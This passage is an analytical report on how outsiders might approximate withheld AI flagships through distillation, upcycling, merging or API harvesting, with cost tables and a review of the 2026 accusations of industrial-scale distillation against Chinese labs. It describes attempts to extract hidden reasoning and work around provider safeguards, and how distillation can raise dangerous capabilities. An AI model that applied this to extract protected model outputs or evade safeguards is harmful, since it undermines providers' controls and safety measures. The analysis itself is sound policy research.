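The 27B model compares even better with Qwen3.7-Max, beating it on seven of the ten benchmarks. Outsiders could therefore get most of what they might have wanted from that flagship in a free download one generation later. The smaller model again falls short on knowledge, trailing by almost 11 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3.6-27B had earlier outscored the 397-billion-parameter open flagship of the Qwen3.5 generation on every major coding benchmark, according to Alibaba Cloud, though its lead on SWE-bench Verified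 was only 77.2 to 76.2. Comparing models from different generations can therefore make size seem almost irrelevant, when much of the smaller model's improvement comes from a newer training recipe.

It is not known whether that recipe included distillation. Neither model card mentions it, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the flagship's training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones and may well have done so again, but these scores can't be used as evidence of what distillation achieves.

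Glimmer was not near the limit for its size. Qwen3.8-27B leads it on all eight benchmarks for which Qwen lists both models, by 2.5 to 21 points. The largest lead is on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen3.8-27B scores 73.0, 3 points below Muse Spark Open. The harnesses may differ, but outsiders who wanted to match Muse Spark on the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests would apparently have done better to start from Alibaba's small model than from Meta's.

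### Llama 4 and a teacher that nobody else can test

With Llama 4, Meta began distilling much earlier in training. Maverick, the released model, has 400 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, according to Codesota. Its teacher, Behemoth, had nearly 2 trillion total and 288 billion active. Meta said in its April 2025 launch announcement that it had "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth, using predictions Behemoth made during its own pretraining.

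By the usual formula, training Maverick on one token takes 6 × 17 billion, or about 100 billion FLOP. Running Behemoth on that token to get its logits takes 2 × 288 billion, or almost 580 billion FLOP, more than five times as much. But Behemoth had to process its own training text anyway, so Meta could save those predictions, reuse them for Maverick, and run Behemoth separately only on new text. Maverick learned from both Behemoth's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and Meta changed the balance between the two during training.

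Meta claimed that distillation from Behemoth substantially improved Maverick's quality across its evaluations. Outsiders cannot use the released weights to separate Behemoth's contribution from the effect of good data. They would need a second Maverick trained on the same data without Behemoth, and Meta has not released one. Meta never released Behemoth either, so outsiders cannot measure how close Maverick came to its teacher. They also cannot repeat the procedure, which requires Behemoth's predictions for a large part of the pretraining text.

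### Why a small student says little about a large one

Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B show what a developer can fit into about 30 billion parameters. Outsiders trying to approximate the flagship may want to enlarge such a model first, possibly to the flagship's size, but none of these families includes a student model enlarged in this way.

This matters most for the missing knowledge. If Glimmer scores badly on Humanity's Last Exam because it lacks room for more facts, a student with 800 billion parameters might learn much more from the same teacher. If instead the teacher's outputs cover facts too thinly, the extra parameters would go largely unused. Both explanations predict the same scores at 30 billion parameters, but very different scores at 800 billion.

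An enlarged student would also differ from a flagship in its internal structure. Qwen3.8-Max has 92 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers, while Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers. Reaching the flagship's 2.4 trillion parameters by upcycling alone would require about 140 copies of every feed-forward block in the smaller model, far more than the 32 experts in Liew and colleagues' largest test.

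Outsiders can now run some of the missing experiments. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B have public weights and vocabularies of the same size, so a builder could probably train both the released 27B model and an enlarged copy of it to match Max's logits directly. Comparing the two students would show how much the added parameters help. Muse Spark Open could also serve as a teacher, but Lambert notes that its licence covers the model's outputs as well, which leaves some legal doubt about using them as training data.

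The Muse family also contains two models of equal size, Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3. PyTorch confirms that they share a base model, so the differences between them come from post-training. Outsiders trying to match version 1.3 starting from Muse Spark Open would not have to add any parameters. Version 1.3 is therefore a much easier target than Muse Wonder, and a poor guide to how hard Muse Wonder would be to match.

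### Meta's risk ratings for Glimmer

Meta relied on the same kind of comparison to infer its ratings for Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control risks, assuming that Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0.

That is fair on average, but Glimmer is hardly weaker in the abilities most relevant to those two risks. It scores 76.0 on SWE-bench Verified against 77.4 for the April model, and it is better at following instructions and working through long documents. SWE-bench Verified tests repairing software, not attacking it, and Muse Spark 1.0 may have been far below the threshold for high risk. Still, the inference has less margin for error than the difference in size suggests, and a modest amount of further training in coding could eliminate that margin.

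Meta tested Glimmer directly on six benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. On VCT, which covers practical virology, Glimmer scored 37.0, between Qwen3.6-27B at 33.7 and Gemma at 43.5. On questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 80.2, ahead of both and close to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 81.9. Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six benchmarks. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, partly because larger open-weight models were already more capable.

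Meta's card describes no test of a Glimmer that someone had retrained, enlarged or merged with other models. Under its general framework, Meta assumes that attackers can train an open-weight model further, so it may have run such tests without listing them. It certainly expects people to modify the model, since it provides the full-precision weights for fine-tuning. A small company could afford to retrain all of these weights, which takes eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

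The comparison with larger open models fills part of this gap. Someone who spent months making Glimmer as capable as Kimi K3 would end up with abilities that a downloadable model already had. The same has been true of matching Muse Spark Open since October. The argument fails only if the rebuilt model surpasses every public model, and anyone aiming for that would have little reason to start from Glimmer when the weights of Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8-Max are also available.

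## Reports of large-scale distillation through commercial APIs

When Meta distilled Muse Spark into Glimmer, it had full access to the teacher. Outsiders get only what an API returns, and the published experiments with commercial APIs were small. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of sending many millions of requests to commercial APIs to distill the models behind them. If the accusations are true, these are by far the largest attempts to learn from flagships whose developers withhold the weights. But nearly all the public evidence is about how many requests the accused companies sent, with very little about how much their models improved.

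### The allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought programming, tool use and other agentic skills, while DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives that month, according to Just Security.

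The reported numbers grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* accused seven Chinese companies and gave new counts for five of them. The last column shows daily averages calculated from the counts and periods.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
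| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

On 30 September, OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It logged 16,000 such requests across 4,000 accounts (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

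Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, issued a memorandum on distillation on 23 April, according to Fudan University. ASIS International reports that he warned that distilled products could appear to match the original models on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In July he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop its new Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

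The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also claim that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper, but publish no figures for either.

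Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the stronger Mythos models, which is Zhipu's attempt on Fable. The Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The government may have information that Anthropic lacks or has not published.

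### The replies

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot also did not answer a later request for comment from CyberScoop before publication.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, dated 27 July 2026, a spokesperson for the Chinese ministry replied that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies have themselves distilled from Chinese models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some independent researchers also saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to its technical innovations instead.

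The ministry is right that American companies also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal training method but objects to covert collection that breaks its terms. Permission matters a great deal legally but doesn't affect how much a student model learns.

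The argument about timing is weaker than it looks, because MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that data collection can start almost at once. Training on the data takes longer, so a very recent teacher may still come too late for a given release, but an older one could be used in time.

### What a count of exchanges measures

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that only the providers can see their own traffic, that nobody outside has checked their counts, and that the counts cover different periods. For example, Anthropic first attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare reports, and later 151 million between May and July. If both figures are complete, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the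 end of July, more than three times its earlier rate. That rate is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after giving its first figure.

Many exchanges never became training examples. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, although it kept some of these for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant to help build its reinforcement learning environments and internal software. Such uses can speed up development, but they are not distillation in the sense of training a student on a teacher's answers.

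Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, estimated how much training data the February counts represent. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly from MiniMax. By comparison, Olmo 3's set of example answers had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable.

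Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used to pretrain Llama 2. Alibaba is unlikely to have post-trained on close to that much. The exchanges may have been shorter, or much of the text may have been repeated, since an agent often resends its whole history at every step. Alternatively, most of the exchanges may have had a purpose other than post-training.

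A small request count can understate the effect of distillation. *s1* needed only 1,000 worked examples to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length, so OpenAI's 16,000 requests could matter if they returned full reasoning, but the published figure does not show how many did.

Measuring the capability gained would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs. The accused companies could make this comparison, but none has published one. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research gave "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores, student sizes or baselines. Without these, readers can't tell whether the students learned something new or, like Hong and colleagues' student, mostly learned to use a skill they already had.

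SCSP concludes that benchmark trends cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from gains due to distillation. By its reading of Epoch AI's combined capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The gap widened during a year when, according to the security agencies, several of the campaigns were under way.

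Unlike outsiders who might start from a small released model, the accused companies also pretrain large models of their own. Kimi K3 has over 90 times as many parameters as Muse Glimmer, and Moonshot says it still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Anything K3 learned from Claude was added to a base model from a different family that took a great deal of compute to train. None of the allegations describes a developer who started with a small model from the teacher's own family and came close to the teacher's level. K3's success is therefore not evidence that someone could approximate a flagship by training Glimmer on a large volume of paid API outputs.

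### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently, and that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on American models. Its February post gives no measurements to support either claim. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it sells the access in question and presents the campaigns as a reason for stricter controls on chip exports. Its claims may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

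A company that can copy from frontier models should need fewer research experiments, and so should spend a larger fraction of its compute on final training runs. Epoch AI compared this fraction across companies, using figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published before going public. Anthropic accuses both of distillation, but only MiniMax's fraction fits the prediction. With data from only three companies, Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive.

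A better test may now be under way. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If Claude's outputs were at the core of these companies' development, their next models should trail American ones by more than seven months, which Epoch AI estimates is the average lag for Chinese models since 2023. The absence of a slowdown would be harder to interpret than a slowdown, because the companies still have the data they collected earlier and can distill other models.

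In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that distillation reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. This seems to be the only independent estimate of the overall effect. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a saving of this size would narrow the gap but probably not close it. For example, if distillation made compute go four times as far, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would perform as if it had 40%.

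The estimate draws on OpenAI's "mini" models as well as the results from Olmo 3 and the models distilled from R1. Epoch AI thinks the mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These votes probably understate the gap, since paid raters in a study by Gudibande and colleagues often missed the weaknesses of imitation models. OpenAI could also use the larger model's logits and full reasoning, which outsiders mostly can't. So a several-fold gain looks more like the upper end of what an outsider could expect across all tasks, although the gain in one narrow skill can be far larger.

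Epoch AI adds that a saving narrows the gap only if the leading companies don't get it too. Those companies do distil their own models, as Anthropic confirms, but mainly to make smaller and cheaper ones. A company training the strongest model has no stronger one to distil from, so the followers have an advantage here.

Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. He explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that its main role is to supply the example answers, typically to about a million prompts, that a developer uses to start post-training. This can help a lot in an area that is new to the developer, such as the research physics questions of the CritPt benchmark, where American models are far ahead. The developer still has to filter data, correct the model's behaviour and run reinforcement learning at length. A teacher's answers cannot replace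 reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Lambert expects distillation's share of the final performance to shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning.

A model builder at the American company Zyphra gives much the same account in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), and adds that companies without a teacher model could pay human experts to write the examples. This would be slower and more expensive, but the examples would be of similar quality. On this view, losing API access would raise Chinese companies' costs, but they could still get the same abilities elsewhere.

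Published experiments support part of this argument. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, outscored the model of the same size distilled from R1 on AIME 2024, so reinforcement learning might have improved the distilled model further.

Other evidence counts against Lambert. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported that training its small Qwen3 models on a larger model's logits took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Distillation from a suitable teacher can therefore replace some reinforcement learning, not just prepare for it. But Alibaba had access to its teacher's logits, so this evidence applies more to downloadable teachers than to commercial APIs.

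Text from an API can still help during reinforcement learning if the teacher grades the student's answers, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Lambert replies that such grading is messy and that nobody could afford to use Fable this way. The objection about price seems overstated. At the $50 per million output tokens that Fortune gives for Fable, a million gradings of 1,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, plus the input charge for the student's answers. For comparison, Moonshot raised $2 billion in May. A very large run could need far more gradings, but the price would not rule out a useful experiment. It is less clear whether the grading would help a strong model, since Hong and colleagues' student gained only 6 points in mathematics when it trained in its reasoning mode.

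Lambert's judgement of DeepSeek is also out of date. In February he called its 150,000 exchanges negligible, which was fair for that number, but Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek was about 80 times as high, over just two weeks. Companies would be unlikely to send so many requests if they got nothing from them. However, they may value Claude mostly for grading, cleaning data or programming, in which case the growth would be weak evidence that their models learn much from its answers.

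Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on Kimi K3 as a teacher, while the US government (Kratsios and the security agencies) maintains that Moonshot used it. Neither side has published evidence that would settle this. Lambert argues from the release dates and how long post-training takes, and Kratsios referred only to information the government holds.

The positions differ less than the tone of the dispute suggests. Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's wording, since a company that saves two-thirds of its compute has paid "a fraction" of the cost. A million good examples could also save a company months of work in a new area, even if they contribute little to the finished model's overall abilities. The security agencies make a much stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. They infer this from the scale of the campaigns,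 but large campaigns don't show that distillation is the core when the same companies also pretrain trillion-parameter models and run their own reinforcement learning.

### What an API exposes

The reports suggest that when a developer sells access to a withheld flagship, others begin imitating it almost immediately. Anyone who pays for Muse Wonder's API, for example, can collect the model's answers. Banning an account stops further collection, but the developer cannot recall the answers already collected, just as it cannot recall released weights.

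Keeping a model internal prevents distillation through an API. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Their restricted access would explain this however useful they might be as teachers. Lambert considered whether companies might limit their best models to their own products to prevent distillation, but thought it unlikely that any leading lab would give up its API soon. Those products also return outputs, so this restriction would make collecting them harder but would not stop it.

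A developer can also distill an internal flagship into the models it sells, much as Meta distilled Behemoth into the smaller Llama 4 models. In Interconnects, Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus line, which he attributes largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Outsiders who train on the outputs of such a model learn from the flagship indirectly and can get only what the intermediate model absorbed.

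Developers can also sell a flagship while restricting its answers in dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards in that area. However, Anthropic also reports that in its own tests, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that result holds up, ordinary programming and reasoning answers can make a student model more dangerous even when the developer blocks dangerous questions.

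## What each method costs beside pretraining a new large model

Anthropic and the US security agencies both say that distillation makes development much cheaper, but neither has published what distillation costs. Judging how cheap a rebuilding method is requires knowing what it costs to pretrain a large model. Llama 4 Behemoth is a convenient example because Meta never released it but published most of the figures needed to estimate its pretraining cost.

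### Pretraining a flagship

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the training mixture for the Llama 4 models as more than 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs), each running at 390 trillion FLOP per second. That is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, so the run would take about 37 million GPU-hours, or 48 days on all 32,000. The GPUs were almost certainly Nvidia H100s, which Meta also used for the smaller Llama 4 models. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100 rental price at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, the run would cost about $109 million.

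The token count is the least certain part of this estimate, because Meta does not say how much of the mixture it used to train Behemoth. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick. If Meta trained Behemoth on the same number, the run would cost $80 million.

The average speed over a whole training run may also be lower than this. Microsoft's page lists 2.38 million GPU-hours for Maverick, about 50% more than the same conversion gives for its size and token count. At Maverick's speed, Behemoth would need 55 million GPU-hours, which would cost $162 million.

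Rental prices add less uncertainty. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 at $2.82 an hour. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). One-year contracts cost $2.35 in March, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Using $2.35 instead of $2.95 lowers every figure here by about 20%, and using $3.53 raises them by about as much. The newer B200 rents for $9.52, so it would lower the bill only if it trained more than 3.2 times as fast as an H100.

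Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of other recent models. The table converts these estimates to costs at the same rate, $2.1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, and includes the models' scores on Epoch's combined capability index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | GPU cost | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | $1.05 billion | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | $139 million | 150.0 |
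| Llama 4 Behemoth | never | 52 | $109 million | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | $69 million | 142.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | $32 million | 144.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | $12 million | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | $9 million | 146.5 |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Even so, compute alone is a poor guide to capability. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Distillation may have helped, since Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is one of the companies accused of distilling American models.

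Comparing a rebuild with Behemoth therefore makes the rebuild look cheap. A project that costs 0.5% of Behemoth's pretraining costs about 5% of Kimi K2.5's. Muse Spark Open may have been fairly cheap to pretrain too, because it has only 42 billion active parameters. Meta has not published its token count, but pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would cost about $16 million.

### Costs outside the final run

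None of these prices includes the experiments that come before a final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the models the two companies released. Denain and Wu had made the same estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

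| Company | Research compute over a year | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%. If Behemoth's final run made up between 10% and 23% of the compute spending behind it, the total would be between $480 million and $1.1 billion. This extrapolation is loose because the shares cover a company's whole output for a year, not a single model.

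Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer doesn't pay for Meta's failed runs, trial runs or data collection, but does pay for their own. Adding layers or experts requires choosing learning rates, initial weights and data, and testing those choices on smaller models first. In Ma and colleagues' widening experiment, the trials used more compute than the main run. Builders can follow published recipes, but most of these come from work on models far smaller than Glimmer.

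Staff can cost more than computing. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Employing ten of them for six months would cost $1.75 million at the American companies' rate, or $0.5 to $1 million at DeepSeek's. Either sum is at least roughly as large as the GPU bill for a fairly ambitious enlargement, as the next table shows.

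### The price of each method

All the projects in this table start from Muse Glimmer, with its 30 billion parameters, and use Behemoth's training speed and the $2.95 price.

| Project | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | GPU cost | API charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train Glimmer further, 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 128,000 | $380,000 | none |
| Lengthen to 45 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²³ | 192,000 | $570,000 | none |
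| Upcycle to eight experts, 1 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²³ | 215,000 | $630,000 | none |
| Merge fine-tuned versions, with a search | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 200 | about $600 | none |
| Distil on 4 billion teacher tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 500 | $1,500 | $200,000 |
| Distil on 100 billion teacher tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 13,000 | $38,000 | $5 million |

Lengthening Glimmer takes 0.5% of Behemoth's compute. A builder could finish that run in a month on 256 GPUs. The upcycled version takes slightly more compute because each token goes through two experts, which raises the active parameters to about 50 billion. The builder also needs enough GPUs to hold all 175 billion parameters in memory.

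A plain merge costs almost nothing, so the figure in the table is for the search for a good one. It assumes the builder tries 1,000 merges and tests each on about 1,000 questions, with 500 tokens per answer. Generating text uses GPUs much less efficiently than training does, so the estimate assumes a tenth of the training speed. An evolutionary search with longer answers could easily cost ten times as much and would still be the cheapest project in the table.

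In distillation, buying the teacher's outputs costs over 100 times as much as training the student. The table uses $50 per million output tokens, the price that Fortune gives for Claude Fable. Its token counts come from Epoch AI, which estimates that distilling R1 takes 4 billion and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At a fifth of Fable's price, the larger set would still cost $1 million, more than any of the enlargements. These figures apply only if the provider permits this use and every token bought ends up in the training set.

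Outsiders will probably train less efficiently than Meta. A commenter on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimates that even Meta used only about 20% of the GPUs' top speed for Behemoth, half of what it achieved with the dense Llama 3 405B. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume pretraining speeds that work out to 148 to 346 trillion FLOP per second. At the lowest of these speeds, GPU costs would be 2.6 times as high, and lengthening Glimmer would cost $1.5 million. If final training were also only 10% to 23% of the project's research compute, the total would reach $6.6 to $15 million. That is as much as pretraining Kimi K2.5 at Meta's speed, although the same overheads would also raise the cost of Kimi K2.5.

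### Cost beside measured gain

None of these Glimmer projects has a measured result, so evidence of gains has to come from the experiments described earlier. The next table gives the cost of those experiments, calculated at the same rate. Each cost covers only what the builders added to existing models, except in the stacking experiment, where it includes all the training.

| Method | Experiment | Cost | Gain | Measured against |
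|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding layers | Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 from 8B to 11.5B | $200 | 2.5 points on average | the original model after the same extra training |
| Adding layers during pretraining | Du and colleagues, 7B | $17,000 | the same loss for 35% less | a from-scratch model costing $26,000 |
| Upcycling | He and colleagues, Nemotron-4 15B, equal compute per token | $190,000 | 0.9 points on MMLU | the dense model after the same extra training |
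| Upcycling | Nakamura and colleagues, 3.7B to 18B | $42,000 | 98% of the gap | an unfinished 13B model costing $156,000 |
| Upcycling and synthetic text | Jiang and colleagues, Marco-Mini | $55,000 | about equal on English tests | Qwen3-4B, costing $1.8 million |
| Merging | Akiba and colleagues, three 7B models | a few hundred dollars | 22 points in Japanese maths | the best ingredient |
| Imitating text | DeepSeek, R1's 32B student | $1,600, plus the teacher's text | 78% of the gap on three benchmarks | R1 |
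| Grading by a teacher | Hong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | about $3,000 | 6 points in maths | the same student in its reasoning mode |

The estimate for Hong and colleagues adds the cost of GPU time to their $1,500 in API charges. They used eight A100s, an older chip than the H100, and their published timings suggest that one pass through the training problems took a little under 500 GPU-hours. Those hours would cost at most $1,400 at the H100 price.

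Ranking the methods by gain per dollar would be misleading. Akiba and colleagues' 22-point gain comes from a single narrow test. The $190,000 method from He and colleagues gained only 0.9 points, but this was over a dense model given the same extra training, which is a much stricter comparison. It gained 6.9 points over the untouched starting model.

The experiments with the best value for money also tend to have the easiest targets: Marco-Mini's was a small model, and Nakamura and colleagues' was unfinished. Only the distillation experiments compared their students with a flagship, mostly in mathematics. Hong and colleagues' student hardly improved on science questions.

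### What changes the ranking

These costs exclude training the starting model. Having to train Glimmer first, on 10 trillion tokens, would add about $3.8 million to each project. The lengthened model would then cost $4.3 million instead of $0.57 million, and upcycling would no longer make sense, since training the final model directly gives a better result for the same total compute. Adding layers could still save money for a developer that plans it from the start and trains the small model only briefly, as Du and colleagues did.

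Merging depends even more on other people's work. One of the models Akiba and colleagues merged came from Japanese-language training that took over 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $30,000 at the H100 price. Training all the specialist models oneself would cost about as much as training one model on all the tasks together, which usually gives a better result. Merging is therefore the cheapest method if good fine-tuned versions already exist, but close to the worst otherwise.

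Without an API, outsiders cannot distil from the flagship, but they can use a teacher with public weights. Generating 100 billion tokens with Muse Spark Open would cost about $180,000, assuming as before that generation runs at a tenth of the training speed. The same amount of text from Fable would cost $5 million. Earlier experiments found that a cheap teacher often worked as well as an expensive one for small students and for mathematics, so losing the API may hardly matter in those cases. It matters more if the withheld model can do something that no public model can.

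The ranking of the methods depends most on the builder's aim. For one skill with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, distillation costing a few thousand dollars has closed most of the gap to a strong teacher. Continued pretraining costs hundreds of times as much, and a builder who needs only that skill has little reason to pay for it.

To match the whole flagship, outsiders also need its knowledge and its performance on long, unfamiliar tasks, and no experiment shows that a small model's relatives can provide those at any of these prices. Spending more on the same methods helps only up to a point. If a builder upcycled Glimmer to roughly Muse Spark Open's total size, with two experts per token, the model would have 50 billion active parameters, against Muse Spark Open's 42 billion. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would cost $6.3 million, while pretraining a model of Muse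 Spark Open's shape from scratch on as many tokens would cost $5.3 million. At that scale, the upcycled model's head start would have to make up for its higher cost per token, and both the experiments and the fitted laws suggest that it fades.

### Starting from a larger open model

Outsiders can download a large model from another developer, or Muse Spark Open itself, instead of starting from the flagship's small relative. This saves them $10 million or more in pretraining. Training Muse Spark Open on 100 billion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about $53,000 of GPU time. That is less than a tenth of the cost of lengthening Glimmer, and Muse Spark Open starts out far more capable.

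The job does need more hardware at once. Hugging Face's figure for retraining Glimmer is eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. If memory grows in proportion to total parameters, Muse Spark Open would need roughly 220, and training on that many would take about three and a half days. The job also needs engineers who can handle a model of this size. For Behemoth, Meta had to rebuild its reinforcement learning software and discard 95% of its example answers, compared with 50% for smaller models, so a recipe that works on a small model may need a lot of changes to work on a large one.

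The larger model costs more to run for as long as it is used. Even with compressed weights, Muse Spark Open needs 700 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least nine H100s and costs about $230,000 a year at the current price. A compressed Glimmer fits on one H100, for about $26,000 a year. Someone who plans to use the model heavily for a narrow task may well prefer to spend more on training a small model.

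A large open model will still differ from the withheld flagship and may be weaker in the ways that matter. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In software and office work, the difference can be hard to see in test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their selection of agentic benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because developers can train models for public benchmarks.

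### Waiting for open models to catch up

The cheapest option is to wait until someone releases an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on the measure:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
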